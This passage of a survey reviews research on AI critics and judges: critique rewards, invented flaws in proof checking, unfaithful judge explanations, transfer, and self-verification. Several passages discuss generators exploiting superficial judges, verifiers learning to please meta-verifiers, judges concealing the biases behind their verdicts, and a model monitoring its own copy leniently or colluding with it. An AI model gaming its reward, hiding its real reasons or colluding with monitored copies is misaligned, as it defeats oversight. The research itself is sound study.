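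Human critiques are expensive, and most preference data contains only verdicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict how well a critique would match a human one. The judge's reward for a right verdict is 1 plus a bonus for its critique. The bonus is based on a human critique where one exists and on MetaRM's prediction elsewhere. A wrong verdict gets no reward, even if the critique looks good. They keep training MetaRM alongside the judge because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

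With the bonus, a 7B judge averaged 63.4% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without it. The paper gives the higher figure as 64.8%, but that doesn't match its seven individual scores. The critiques also became more specific, using words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using these critiques, 87.2% of the revised programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% when it used critiques from the judge trained on verdicts alone.

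A single number shows how good a critique is but not what it missed. *EnGRICH*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), keeps that information. It uses 12,000 examples with human critiques and 48,000 with verdicts only. One model learns from the human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a particular pair of answers should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. The critique's score is

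2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

If a critique matches three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong, it scores 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. If it had omitted both of the other points, it would score 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A false statement therefore lowers the score more than an omission does. As in the previous method, only critiques with correct verdicts earn credit.

The list also helps when every critique in a group reaches the wrong verdict, since the judge would otherwise learn nothing from that group. *EnGRICH* shows the judge one of its failed critiques with the key points and their marks, but not the right verdict, and asks it to try again. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the failed one, and the judge can then learn from the group.

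The model that lists the key points continues to train on examples without human critiques. It gets a higher reward when critiques with correct verdicts score higher against its lists than critiques with wrong ones. This reward could eventually favour points that predict the verdict over points that people care about, so the training also includes examples with human critiques.

Li and colleagues counted a critique as poor if GPT-5.5 rated its agreement with the main human arguments at 0.5 or less. With their judge based on Gemma 3 12B, 17.1% of right verdicts came with a poor critique, compared with 25.8% when they removed the reward for key points. Removing the reward also lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.3% to 68.2%. But the judge with the reward scored only 19 out of 100 on another measure of overlap with human critiques, on examples where every judge in the comparison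 was right, so a low rate of poor critiques doesn't mean that the judge gives most of the reasons a person would.

### Effects on a generator trained with the judge

A judge's reasons may matter even when a generator sees only its verdicts, because the generator can exploit a judge that relies on superficial features. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8B generator with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The judges' accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks, but RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 59% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The generator trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

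This comparison involves only two judges, which differ in size and training as well as in their reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues make a more controlled comparison between two judges that started from the same model and differed only in their training reward. One judge was rewarded only for its verdicts, and the generator trained with it scored 62.0% on a creative-writing test. The other was also rewarded for its reasons, and the generator trained with it scored 69.1%. However, the second judge was also more accurate, so the gain could come from better verdicts. Both results fit the idea that poor reasons are a warning sign, but neither shows how much harm poor reasons do when judges are equally accurate.

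### Invented flaws

A critic can also describe a flaw that doesn't exist, as CriticGPT sometimes did with bugs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to prevent this when they trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Experts scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The critic, which the paper calls a verifier, reads a proof without a reference solution, lists any problems and gives a score. At first, its reward was

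score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

A verifier earned the full reward for giving 0 to a proof the experts had scored 0, as long as its output had the right format, even if the error it described did not exist.

The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses, and trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, up to 1, multiplies the verifier's reward:

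reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's rating

The verifier's reward can now be zero even when its score is correct, if its analysis describes an error that isn't in the proof. On proofs held out from training, the average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained equally accurate.

The meta-verifier gave both of those ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the rise could therefore come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, as can happen with any judge used as a reward. Expert ratings from before and after that training would be stronger evidence, but the paper doesn't report any.

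The meta-verifier also checks the problems that an analysis reports rather than searching for those it leaves out. The score reward discourages omissions only when they lead to a wrong score. A verifier that finds one of two fatal errors can still earn the full reward, because one error is enough to reject the proof, but repairing the proof requires knowing about both.

Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues use this fact to label new proofs without experts. The verifier analyses each proof many times. The meta-verifier then checks each analysis that reports a problem, repeating the check several times and taking a majority vote on whether the analysis is valid. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes the label. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are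 thrown out. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

The finished system writes proofs as well as checking them, and its results are some indirect evidence that the checks work. For the hardest problems, it kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Experts graded the best proofs and gave the system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition and full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs for the problems it solved had passed every check. This suggests that the verifier rarely approves a bad proof after that many attempts, but it is weaker evidence that each individual criticism is accurate.

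The same approach may work less well outside mathematics, where it is harder to tell whether a flaw is real. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked three models whether critiques of answers in HelpSteer3 were correct. On a small set of 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the researchers' labels 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When the models instead compared each critique's main arguments with a human critique, agreement rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, these models had no special training for the task, but the results suggest human critiques are still valuable where there is no proof to check.

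### Agreement with people and faithfulness

A critique is faithful if it states the reasons that produced the verdict. An unfaithful critique can still agree with what people would say. For example, a judge might choose an answer because it is longer, then write the same explanation a careful person would have given. If it instead wrote "I chose this answer because it is longer", the critique would be faithful, even though length is a poor reason.

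The studies of human reasons measure agreement, and DeepSeek's meta-verifier measures whether reported flaws are real. Neither shows what produced the verdict. To find that out, one has to change a possible cause and observe what happens to the verdict and the explanation.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this with false labels in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. In one test, the researchers labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge chose an answer when it was labelled 2025 rather than 1950, and how often the judge's explanation mentioned the date.

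| Judge | Shift, factual | Mentions date | Shift, creative | Mentions date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the creative texts and never mentioned the date. Some of its explanations must be leaving out a real cause, because the label changed dozens of verdicts. A faithful judge wouldn't need to mention the date every time, though, since many verdicts stayed the same whichever answer had the newer label. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same kinds of labels and texts, also found that explanations never mentioned the labels. Mentioning a bias doesn't remove it, since Gemma and Qwen often cited the dates of factual answers and still favoured the newer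 ones.

The judges had to give their choice first and a short reason afterwards, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. Critics that write their reasoning before the verdict might do better, because the verdict can then depend on what they wrote. But they could still favour an answer from the start and write reasons to support it.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also examined explanations when the verdict stayed the same. Their judges compared a summary by a language model with one by an older program that copies sentences from the source. The researchers hid the labels showing which was which, showed the true ones, swapped them or added a meaningless badge. They call a judge cue-invariant if these changes affect neither its verdicts nor measurable features of its explanations, such as their wording. The judges often failed this test, and false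 labels could shift an explanation towards the label even when the verdict did not change.

Their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge write notes on each summary, citing passages from the source, and then score and rank the summaries using only those notes, which it can't edit. This made judges considerably less sensitive to labels than asking for a verdict directly or having them reason through a list of criteria. Fixed notes prevent a judge from rewriting the evidence to suit its choice, but a label could still affect which passages it cites. Cue-invariance is also only a partial test, because a judge that ignores every label may still rely on length without saying so.

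The experiments that rewarded judges for their reasons did not include tests of this kind, so they don't show whether the improved reasons were also more faithful. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that conflicted with its own reasoning, which shows that the reward needs to cover the verdict too. Rewarding both encourages the judge to make them consistent, but it could do so by choosing a verdict first and then writing the reasons people usually give for it.

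A direct test of a critic of mathematical solutions would be to correct the step it criticises and ask for a new verdict. If the critique gave the real reason and the solution has no other errors, the verdict should change to "correct". A critic whose verdict depends only on the final answer could also pass if the correction changed that answer. A stricter test would therefore compare the critic's verdicts on two solutions with the same final answer, one with the faulty step and one without it.

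## Transfer to new subjects and to answers by other models

If a critic responds to real faults rather than to quirks of its training answers, it should still work when the subject changes or another model writes the answers. Developers need both kinds of transfer because reliable labels are scarce outside mathematics and code, and the model that most needs checking is often newer and stronger than those that wrote the critic's training answers.

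### From code to everyday questions

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to criticise short programs, then tested it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. CriticGPT wrote a critique of each answer without using its search. When the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques and gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

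The 24% covers only the answers CriticGPT flagged, so it doesn't show that CriticGPT quadrupled the number of problems found. If it flagged 250 answers out of 1,000, the contractors would have marked down 60 of them, as many as if they had reread all 1,000 without help. They would have reviewed 750 fewer answers but found no extra problems. If it flagged 500, they would have marked down 120, twice as many as without help.

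The contractors in the first group had also read the critique, which could have shown them a real fault or persuaded them of a false one. A cleaner test would give other contractors the same flagged answers without the critiques. If they marked down 15% of the answers, for example, CriticGPT's choice of answers would explain the rise from 6% to 15%, and reading the critiques would explain the rest.

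The result still suggests that some of CriticGPT's ability carried over. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, contractors found more problems and the critiques contained fewer invented ones. But that reward model was also trained on ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers, so this ability may not all come from training on code critiques. The reported rates also combine answers with and without code.

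Xie and colleagues trained CTRL's critic using unit tests on programs, then tested it on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers by GPT-4o to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Most of the subjects were new to the critic, a stronger model had written the answers, and the critic had to compare two answers instead of judging one. It chose correctly 64.3% of the time, about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and did better on code than on the test as a whole.

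Guessing would score 50%, and with 350 pairs the margin of error is about 5 points either way. The critic started as a model that could already compare answers to some extent, so its score shows that a critic trained only on code can judge other subjects, but not how much of that ability came from the training.

### From familiar mathematics to new problems

Xi and colleagues report that Critique-RL raised accuracy on tasks outside its training data by an average of 5.70 points across two tests, using a 7B generator and a 7B critic. The table gives the generator's accuracy after revision, in percent. All the critics in the table were trained on the same three sets of mathematics problems.

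| Critic | SVAMP | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 19.4 |
| Imitation only | 83.0 | 20.5 |
| Retroformer | 84.0 | 20.0 |
| CTRL | 85.1 | 21.1 |
| Critique-RL | 89.7 | 21.4 |

Most of the average gain comes from SVAMP, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. SVAMP consists of simple word problems, much like the grade-school problems in the training data. TheoremQA is a harder test of transfer because its questions also cover physics, engineering and finance. Accuracy on TheoremQA rose by 2.0 points, and Critique-RL scored only 0.3 points higher than CTRL.

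### Grading criteria for health and research questions

A critic's knowledge may transfer better if it writes grading criteria for another model to apply. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, trained Qwen3-8B to write a rubric for each question, while a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored answers against it. A good rubric should lead the small judge to score the better of two answers higher, so the reward is

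reward = 0.7 × (score of better answer − score of worse answer) + 0.3 × format is valid (1 or 0)

If the judge scores the two answers 0.8 and 0.5, a valid rubric earns 0.51. Training needs no human labels because the same model also learns to answer questions and generates the answer pairs itself. In one type of pair, a recent answer counts as better than one from earlier in training.

This reward favours criteria that a weak judge can check. For a problem about the largest area with a perimeter of 48, the trained model put the expected answer, 144, in the rubric, so the judge only had to look for that number. Criteria containing specific expected values rose from 6.9% to 19.3% of the total. But a wrong value in the rubric would lead the judge to reward wrong answers.

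The researchers tested the models' rubrics on HealthBench and ResearchQA, which come with rubrics written by experts. GPT-4.1 used the experts' rubrics to decide which of two long answers was better. Qwen3-1.7B then judged the same pairs using each model's rubrics. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which Qwen3-1.7B agreed with GPT-4.1. The "clear" columns leave out pairs with nearly equal scores under the experts' rubrics.

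| Rubric writer | HealthBench | HealthBench, clear | ResearchQA | ResearchQA, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 58.4 | 59.0 | 59.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 53.0 | 55.0 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 51.0 | 65.3 |

EvoLM did best in every column, although its training questions came from general chat, mathematics, code and scientific literature, not from long research tasks. But agreement of 58% or 59% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper describes EvoLM's lead as growing on clear pairs, but the lead grew in only one of the four comparisons, against untrained Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA.

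The comparison with GPT-4.1 also depends on the judge, Qwen3-1.7B. EvoLM was trained to write rubrics that this judge could use, while GPT-4.1 had no such training. A stronger judge might make better use of GPT-4.1's rubrics, so the result doesn't show that EvoLM has more knowledge about health.

The rubrics helped some judges that were not used in training. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 39.7% with rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B to 62.4% with rubrics from EvoLM. The same change raised accuracy from 40.5% to 43.9% with OLMo-3-7B, which is from another model family, but lowered it from 30.1% to 28.7% with Mistral-7B. Rubrics that suit one judge may therefore transfer best to other models in the same family.

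### Guiding a different generator

A critic trained on one model's mistakes may be less useful for critiquing another model's answers. Xie and colleagues paired CTRL's critic, which had trained only on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder, with GPT-4o, a stronger model. The table gives GPT-4o's pass rates (in percent) on three programming benchmarks after five rounds of critique and revision.

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ | Average |
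|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first answer only | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 | 43.53 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 19.52 | 35.54 | 76.08 | 43.71 |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.61 | 35.18 | 76.61 | 44.13 |
| CTRL | 25.45 | 34.11 | 77.94 | 45.83 |

On CodeContests, the trained critic helped GPT-4o even though it was the weaker model, while GPT-4o's own critiques did not help. With the trained critic, GPT-4o corrected more of its wrong answers than with the untrained critic (10% against 7%) and made fewer of its right answers wrong (15% against 31%).

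But the gain didn't extend to all programming. On MBPP+, a set of basic tasks, CTRL's critic made almost no difference, and on LiveCodeBench it helped less than the untrained critic or GPT-4o's own critiques. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with 112 problems and five attempts at each, so the gap of about 1.4 points between CTRL and the untrained critic amounts to fewer than two problems and could easily be chance.

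Before training their critic, Xie and colleagues paired generators and critics of different sizes and gave the critics access to test results. They conclude that critics weaker than their generators typically reduce performance, but across the three such pairings, it fell by 9%, stayed the same and rose by 30%. These changes appear to amount to a few problems at most, from a starting point of about ten solved, so they are weak evidence of how strong a critic needs to be.

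Xi and colleagues also paired their 7B critics with two other generators, Qwen2.5-72B and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes long chains of reasoning. The table compares Critique-RL with a critic trained only to imitate examples. All figures are percentages.

| Generator and test | No critic | Imitation critic | Critique-RL | Imitation critic's verdicts | Critique-RL's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
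| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, MATH-500 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 86.6 | 83.4 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, TheoremQA | 21.4 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, TheoremQA | 21.6 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 24.4 | 51.1 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Critique-RL's ability to judge answers transferred well. A critic that approved every answer by the larger generator, Qwen2.5-72B, would be right 79.1% of the time, and the imitation critic did barely better. Critique-RL's verdicts were right 89.2% of the time. Yet the generator's accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, so better verdicts did not lead to many more successful revisions.

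On TheoremQA, Critique-RL's verdicts were about twice as accurate as the imitation critic's but still poor. More than 78% of the first answers were wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right that often. Critique-RL must therefore have approved a large share of the wrong answers.

The last row also shows why a gain after revision can be a misleading measure of the critic's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 gained 8.1 points with an imitation critic whose verdicts were hardly more accurate than approving every answer. Much of that gain probably came from having a second attempt. With Critique-RL, whose verdicts were right twice as often, the gain was only 0.6 points larger.

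A critic used in training must evaluate answers from a generator that keeps changing. Li and colleagues used EvoLM's finished rubrics to train two generators not involved in developing them. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, Qwen3-4B reached 65.2%, against 64.4% with GPT-4.1's rubrics, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 46.9%, against 45.7%. Most of each difference comes from a single benchmark. On HumanEval+, a programming test, Qwen3-4B scored 7.8 points higher with EvoLM's rubrics than with GPT-4.1's, but Llama scored 8.6 points lower.

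In the same study, the judge that was most accurate on fixed answers gave the worst results when used as a source of reward. A scalar reward model from the Skywork series scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, while EvoLM's rubrics with the small judge scored 46.0%. But Qwen3-8B averaged 59.7% after training with the scalar model and 69.3% after training with EvoLM. The paper attributes this to over-optimisation, since the scalar model stayed fixed while EvoLM's rubrics adapted to the generator's new answers. Adaptation can't explain the whole gap, because a generator trained with fixed GPT-4.1 prompts averaged 66.7%.

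### Judging one's own answers

Many critics start as copies of the generator they judge, so the two probably share mistakes. To test whether this matters, Lu and colleagues had 21 models judge their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The models, none of which had special training as a critic, came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They answered questions from nine sets, ranging from sudoku to social science.

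Verifier gain is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the generator's overall accuracy. It was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged other models in the same family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from judging their own answers. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models.

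An example shows how shared errors could cause this. Say a generator gets 60 of 100 answers right. Of its 40 wrong answers, 10 are careless slips and 30 come from mistaken beliefs, such as a misremembered formula. Any judge accepts 90% of the right answers. It catches 80% of the wrong ones, but only 10% of those that come from a mistaken belief it shares.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
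|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself, sharing all 30 errors of belief | 54 | 29 | 65% | 5 points |
| An unrelated model, sharing 10 of them | 54 | 15 | 78% | 18 points |

The unrelated model doesn't have to be better at mathematics. It only has to make different mistakes.

To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues converted solutions from 12 models into lists of numbers representing their content, then compared the lists to measure how similar the solutions were. The more a judge's solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Among unrelated models, verifier gain also tended to be lower when solutions were more similar, but within model families the gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

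They repeated the analysis using the probability the judge assigned to each token of the generator's solution. Between families, when the average log-probability was 0.1 higher, the share of wrong answers accepted was about 4.6 percentage points higher and verifier gain was about 1.8 points lower. Within families, the share accepted was 2.4 points higher, but verifier gain hardly changed.

The stronger models may also gain little because they have already checked their work. The researchers found at least one phrase such as "wait" or "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a model corrects a slip while solving, a second check has fewer easy errors to catch. The phrases are a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

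Reasoning training strengthened the pattern in the two Qwen families. The models became much better at solving problems and at judging answers from unrelated models, but they gained less from judging their own answers.

The comparison between families has a weakness, because the generators differ in ability as well as in their relationship to the judge. When a strong model judges itself, the generator is also strong, which leaves little room for improvement. Many of the unrelated models it judges are weaker, and verifier gain can be larger for that reason alone. A strong model's remaining errors may also be harder for anyone to notice.

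A fairer test would compare the generator's verdicts on a fixed set of its own answers with the verdicts of an unrelated model that solves problems equally well. Without such a test, the size of an unrelated judge's advantage is uncertain, although the results on similarity make a real advantage likely.

Verification also helped more on mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on specialist or everyday knowledge. When the generator gets a fact wrong, an unrelated judge can help only if it has learned the correct one.

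*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 17 models, including GPT-4 and the Llama 2 family, judged answers. Stronger models were generally better critics, but weaker ones sometimes judged a stronger model's answers more accurately than the stronger model did. This was an early sign that weaker models could be useful critics, though the models tested are now long out of date.

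### Recognising one's own writing

A judge might also favour an answer because it recognises the writing as its own. This would be a particular concern for AI safety if a model monitored a copy of itself, since it might treat the copy leniently or even cooperate with it. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether up to 21 models could recognise their own writing, including summaries, conversations, code and answers to safety questions.

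The results depended heavily on how the researchers presented the task. Models generally did better when given two answers and asked to pick their own than when given one answer and asked whether they had written it. They also did better when the answers appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's earlier replies. These differences help explain why previous studies disagreed about whether models can recognise their own text.

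Much of the models' apparent ability to recognize their own answers came from judging quality, because they tended to claim the better answer as their own. The researchers compared the models' Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes between chatbots. With a 100-point lead, the higher-rated model is expected to win about 64% of these votes. When models had to pick out their own answer from two in a user's message, each extra 100 points over the other model raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Against much stronger models, they often did worse than chance because they claimed the other model's answer.

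Quality doesn't fully explain the models' accuracy. In the same test, the researchers estimated how accurate each model would be against another with the same Elo rating. The estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations and clearly above it for 17. But Elo ratings average over many kinds of question, so two models with equal ratings may differ in quality on a particular task. The study also did not control for the answers' length or correctness.

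St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to identify their own answers, to see whether recognising those answers affects how a model judges them. Each model then ranked answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, including answers it had written before the fine-tuning. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven versions of the training.

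The researchers also trained two models to claim another model's answers as their own. After this training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked those of a larger GPT-OSS model 0.33 places higher. This suggests that a model can rank an answer higher because it believes it wrote that answer. These shifts would be hard to explain if training had only made the models more sensitive to style in general.

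The study did not measure whether the new rankings were less accurate, and a judge that moves its own answers up is wrong only if they did not deserve the higher place. The models also learned to recognise their own answers through deliberate training, so the results show what could happen if other training had the same effect, not how biased ordinary judges are. Removing model names from the answers would not prevent this bias, because the judge relies on the text.

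### General models and planted errors

General-purpose models have improved so much that some new subjects may not need a specialised critic. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested this on economics papers that estimate the effects of public policies. They have used AI to write 1,000 such papers, far too many to check by hand. Their benchmark, CRED, is based on a list of errors that such papers can contain and measures how often a model finds errors planted in them.

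The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found about five in six. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%, roughly eighteen months after the first reasoning models. The lowest price at which a model could find half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 over the past year.

The 99% applies to papers with one planted error. Recall falls when a paper contains more than one, perhaps because a model stops looking carefully after it finds something. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 18 model configurations on papers with two errors, compared with 80 on papers with one, and the 18 did not yet include all the newest models. They also found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person should check.

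There is also no precision figure for the model that reached 99% recall. An expert helped check whether reported errors were real, but that test used Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when the researchers chose a model for the test.

Planted errors also make the test different from ordinary reviewing. The researchers know what they planted, so they can tell when a model misses it, but a paper may also contain errors that nobody knows about, and missing one of those doesn't lower the score. The planted errors come from CRED's own list, which its developers expect to extend, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well models find other kinds of error. A model that finds a definite mistake, such as a wrong number, may still be unable to judge whether a study's assumptions are reasonable or whether a flaw is serious enough to change the study's conclusion.

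Papers that their authors later corrected would provide natural errors with known answers, but only errors that someone had already noticed. To estimate how many errors a model misses, experts would have to search a sample of papers thoroughly. This would be even slower than the expert marking for *Hard2Verify*, because they would also have to check a policy study's data and code.

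## Whether learning to judge improves a model's own answers

A model trained as a critic can still answer questions, so researchers can test whether learning to judge has also made it better at answering. If it has, answers marked right or wrong are useful training data even for developers who don't need a critic. Models often judge better than they answer, but this doesn't show whether learning to judge improves answering, because training could improve one skill without changing the other.

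### Learning from critiques by a stronger model

*Critique Fine-Tuning* trains a model to read a question and an answer that may be wrong, then reproduce GPT-4o's critique of that answer. Ordinary fine-tuning would train it to reproduce a good answer instead. In one example, the answer says that mitosis produces eggs and sperm, and the critique explains that meiosis does. At test time, the model sees only a question and answers it without writing a critique.

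The researchers took 50,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites that is about two-thirds mathematics. Older open models had extracted and tidied the answers, and GPT-4o judged about 44% of them wrong. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics tests for this training and for three kinds of ordinary fine-tuning on sets of the same size.

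| What the model learned to reproduce | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained model) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| The original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers that GPT-4o approved | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat the best of the other methods by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points, which the paper summarises as 4 to 10. The 10.4-point gain is over a weak baseline, since no ordinary fine-tuning method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by as much as one point. The average also gives two very small tests the same weight as the larger ones, so a single question on AIME 2024, which has 30, moves it by more than half a point.

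Much of the gain could come from GPT-4o rather than from critiques. Training on GPT-4o's own answers partly controls for this, because the same model wrote the training text. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.0%, slightly better than with GPT-4o's answers but 5.1 points worse than with GPT-4o's critiques. The quality of the teacher mattered nearly as much as the choice between critiques and answers. The paper did not test critiques from a model no stronger than the student, which would show how much of the benefit remains without a stronger teacher.

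After training on GPT-4o's critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 67.5% on the AMC 2023 competition and 20.0% on AIME 2024, where GPT-4o itself scored 47.5% and 9.3%, so it did not simply copy what GPT-4o knew. It had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and the critiques may have taught it to use that knowledge. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates general conversation out of 10, also rose from 4.79 to 6.49, compared with 5.38 after training on GPT-4o's answers. A pretrained model has a lot to learn about how to respond to questions, and part of the gain in mathematics may have come from learning that.

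The length of the critiques explains little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2% when trained on critiques about as short as ordinary answers. The critiques also didn't have to be very accurate. The researchers checked 50 by hand and found mistakes in about 20%. In one, GPT-4o approved a solution to a quadratic equation that has −5 where the correct root has −25. The paper's correction of that critique is also wrong, because it keeps an arithmetic error from earlier in the solution.

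The model trained on critiques averaged 50.2% on five tests after one hour of training on eight H100 processors. SimpleRL, a model trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point, averaged 50.9% but took 1,152 processor-hours to train. This comparison leaves out the cost of having GPT-4o write 50,000 critiques.

Training a model to imitate critiques doesn't always improve its own answers. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an instruction-tuned model that answers questions about images, using 40,000 pairs of answers. Each pair came with a label for the better answer and a critique by a GPT model. Across 22 tests of answering, the model averaged 53.7% before training and 52.8% after imitating the critiques. When the researchers discarded the critiques and rewarded the model for choosing the better answer, it averaged 56.4%. These averages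 are calculated from the published scores and exclude two tests of judging.

### Rewarding verdicts alone

Reinforcement learning on verdicts doesn't require a teacher to write critiques. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to compare learning to judge with learning to answer. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. They rewarded one copy for correct answers and the other only for correct verdicts on its own answers.

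At each step, the copy learning to judge writes eight answers to each of 128 problems, and a program marks them. The researchers discard problems on which every answer was wrong and pick 128 answers, half right and half wrong, from a variety of problems. The model writes eight judgements of each answer, and GRPO updates it from those judgements. The reward does not depend on how well the model solved the problems itself.

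Three other projects also include a model trained only to judge. One is Wang and colleagues' image model. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on worked reasoning, then trained it to judge answers to mathematics problems. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B to judge programs. The table shows how well each model answered questions after this training, as an average percentage over several tests.

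| Model and subject of the tests | Before | Trained only to answer | Trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | – | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | – | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | – | 38.9 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 74.0 | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, images and video | 53.7 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 44.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

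In every row but the last, learning to judge improved a model's answers about as much as learning to answer did. Wang and colleagues report a 5.7% relative gain over the starting model, or 3.1 points on an average that includes the two tests of judging. Without those tests, and with the same reasoning prompt used throughout, the gain is 2.7 points.

The parity would be more impressive if training to answer had worked better. Chen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include the untrained models, but another of their tests includes one. In that test, each version of the 1.5B model was scored by voting over 32 answers on four sets of problems. The untrained model averaged 23.1%, the one trained to answer 23.4% and the one trained to judge 25.1%. By this measure, training to answer achieved almost nothing. Voting can hide an improvement in single answers, though, so training to answer may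 have helped more than these figures suggest.

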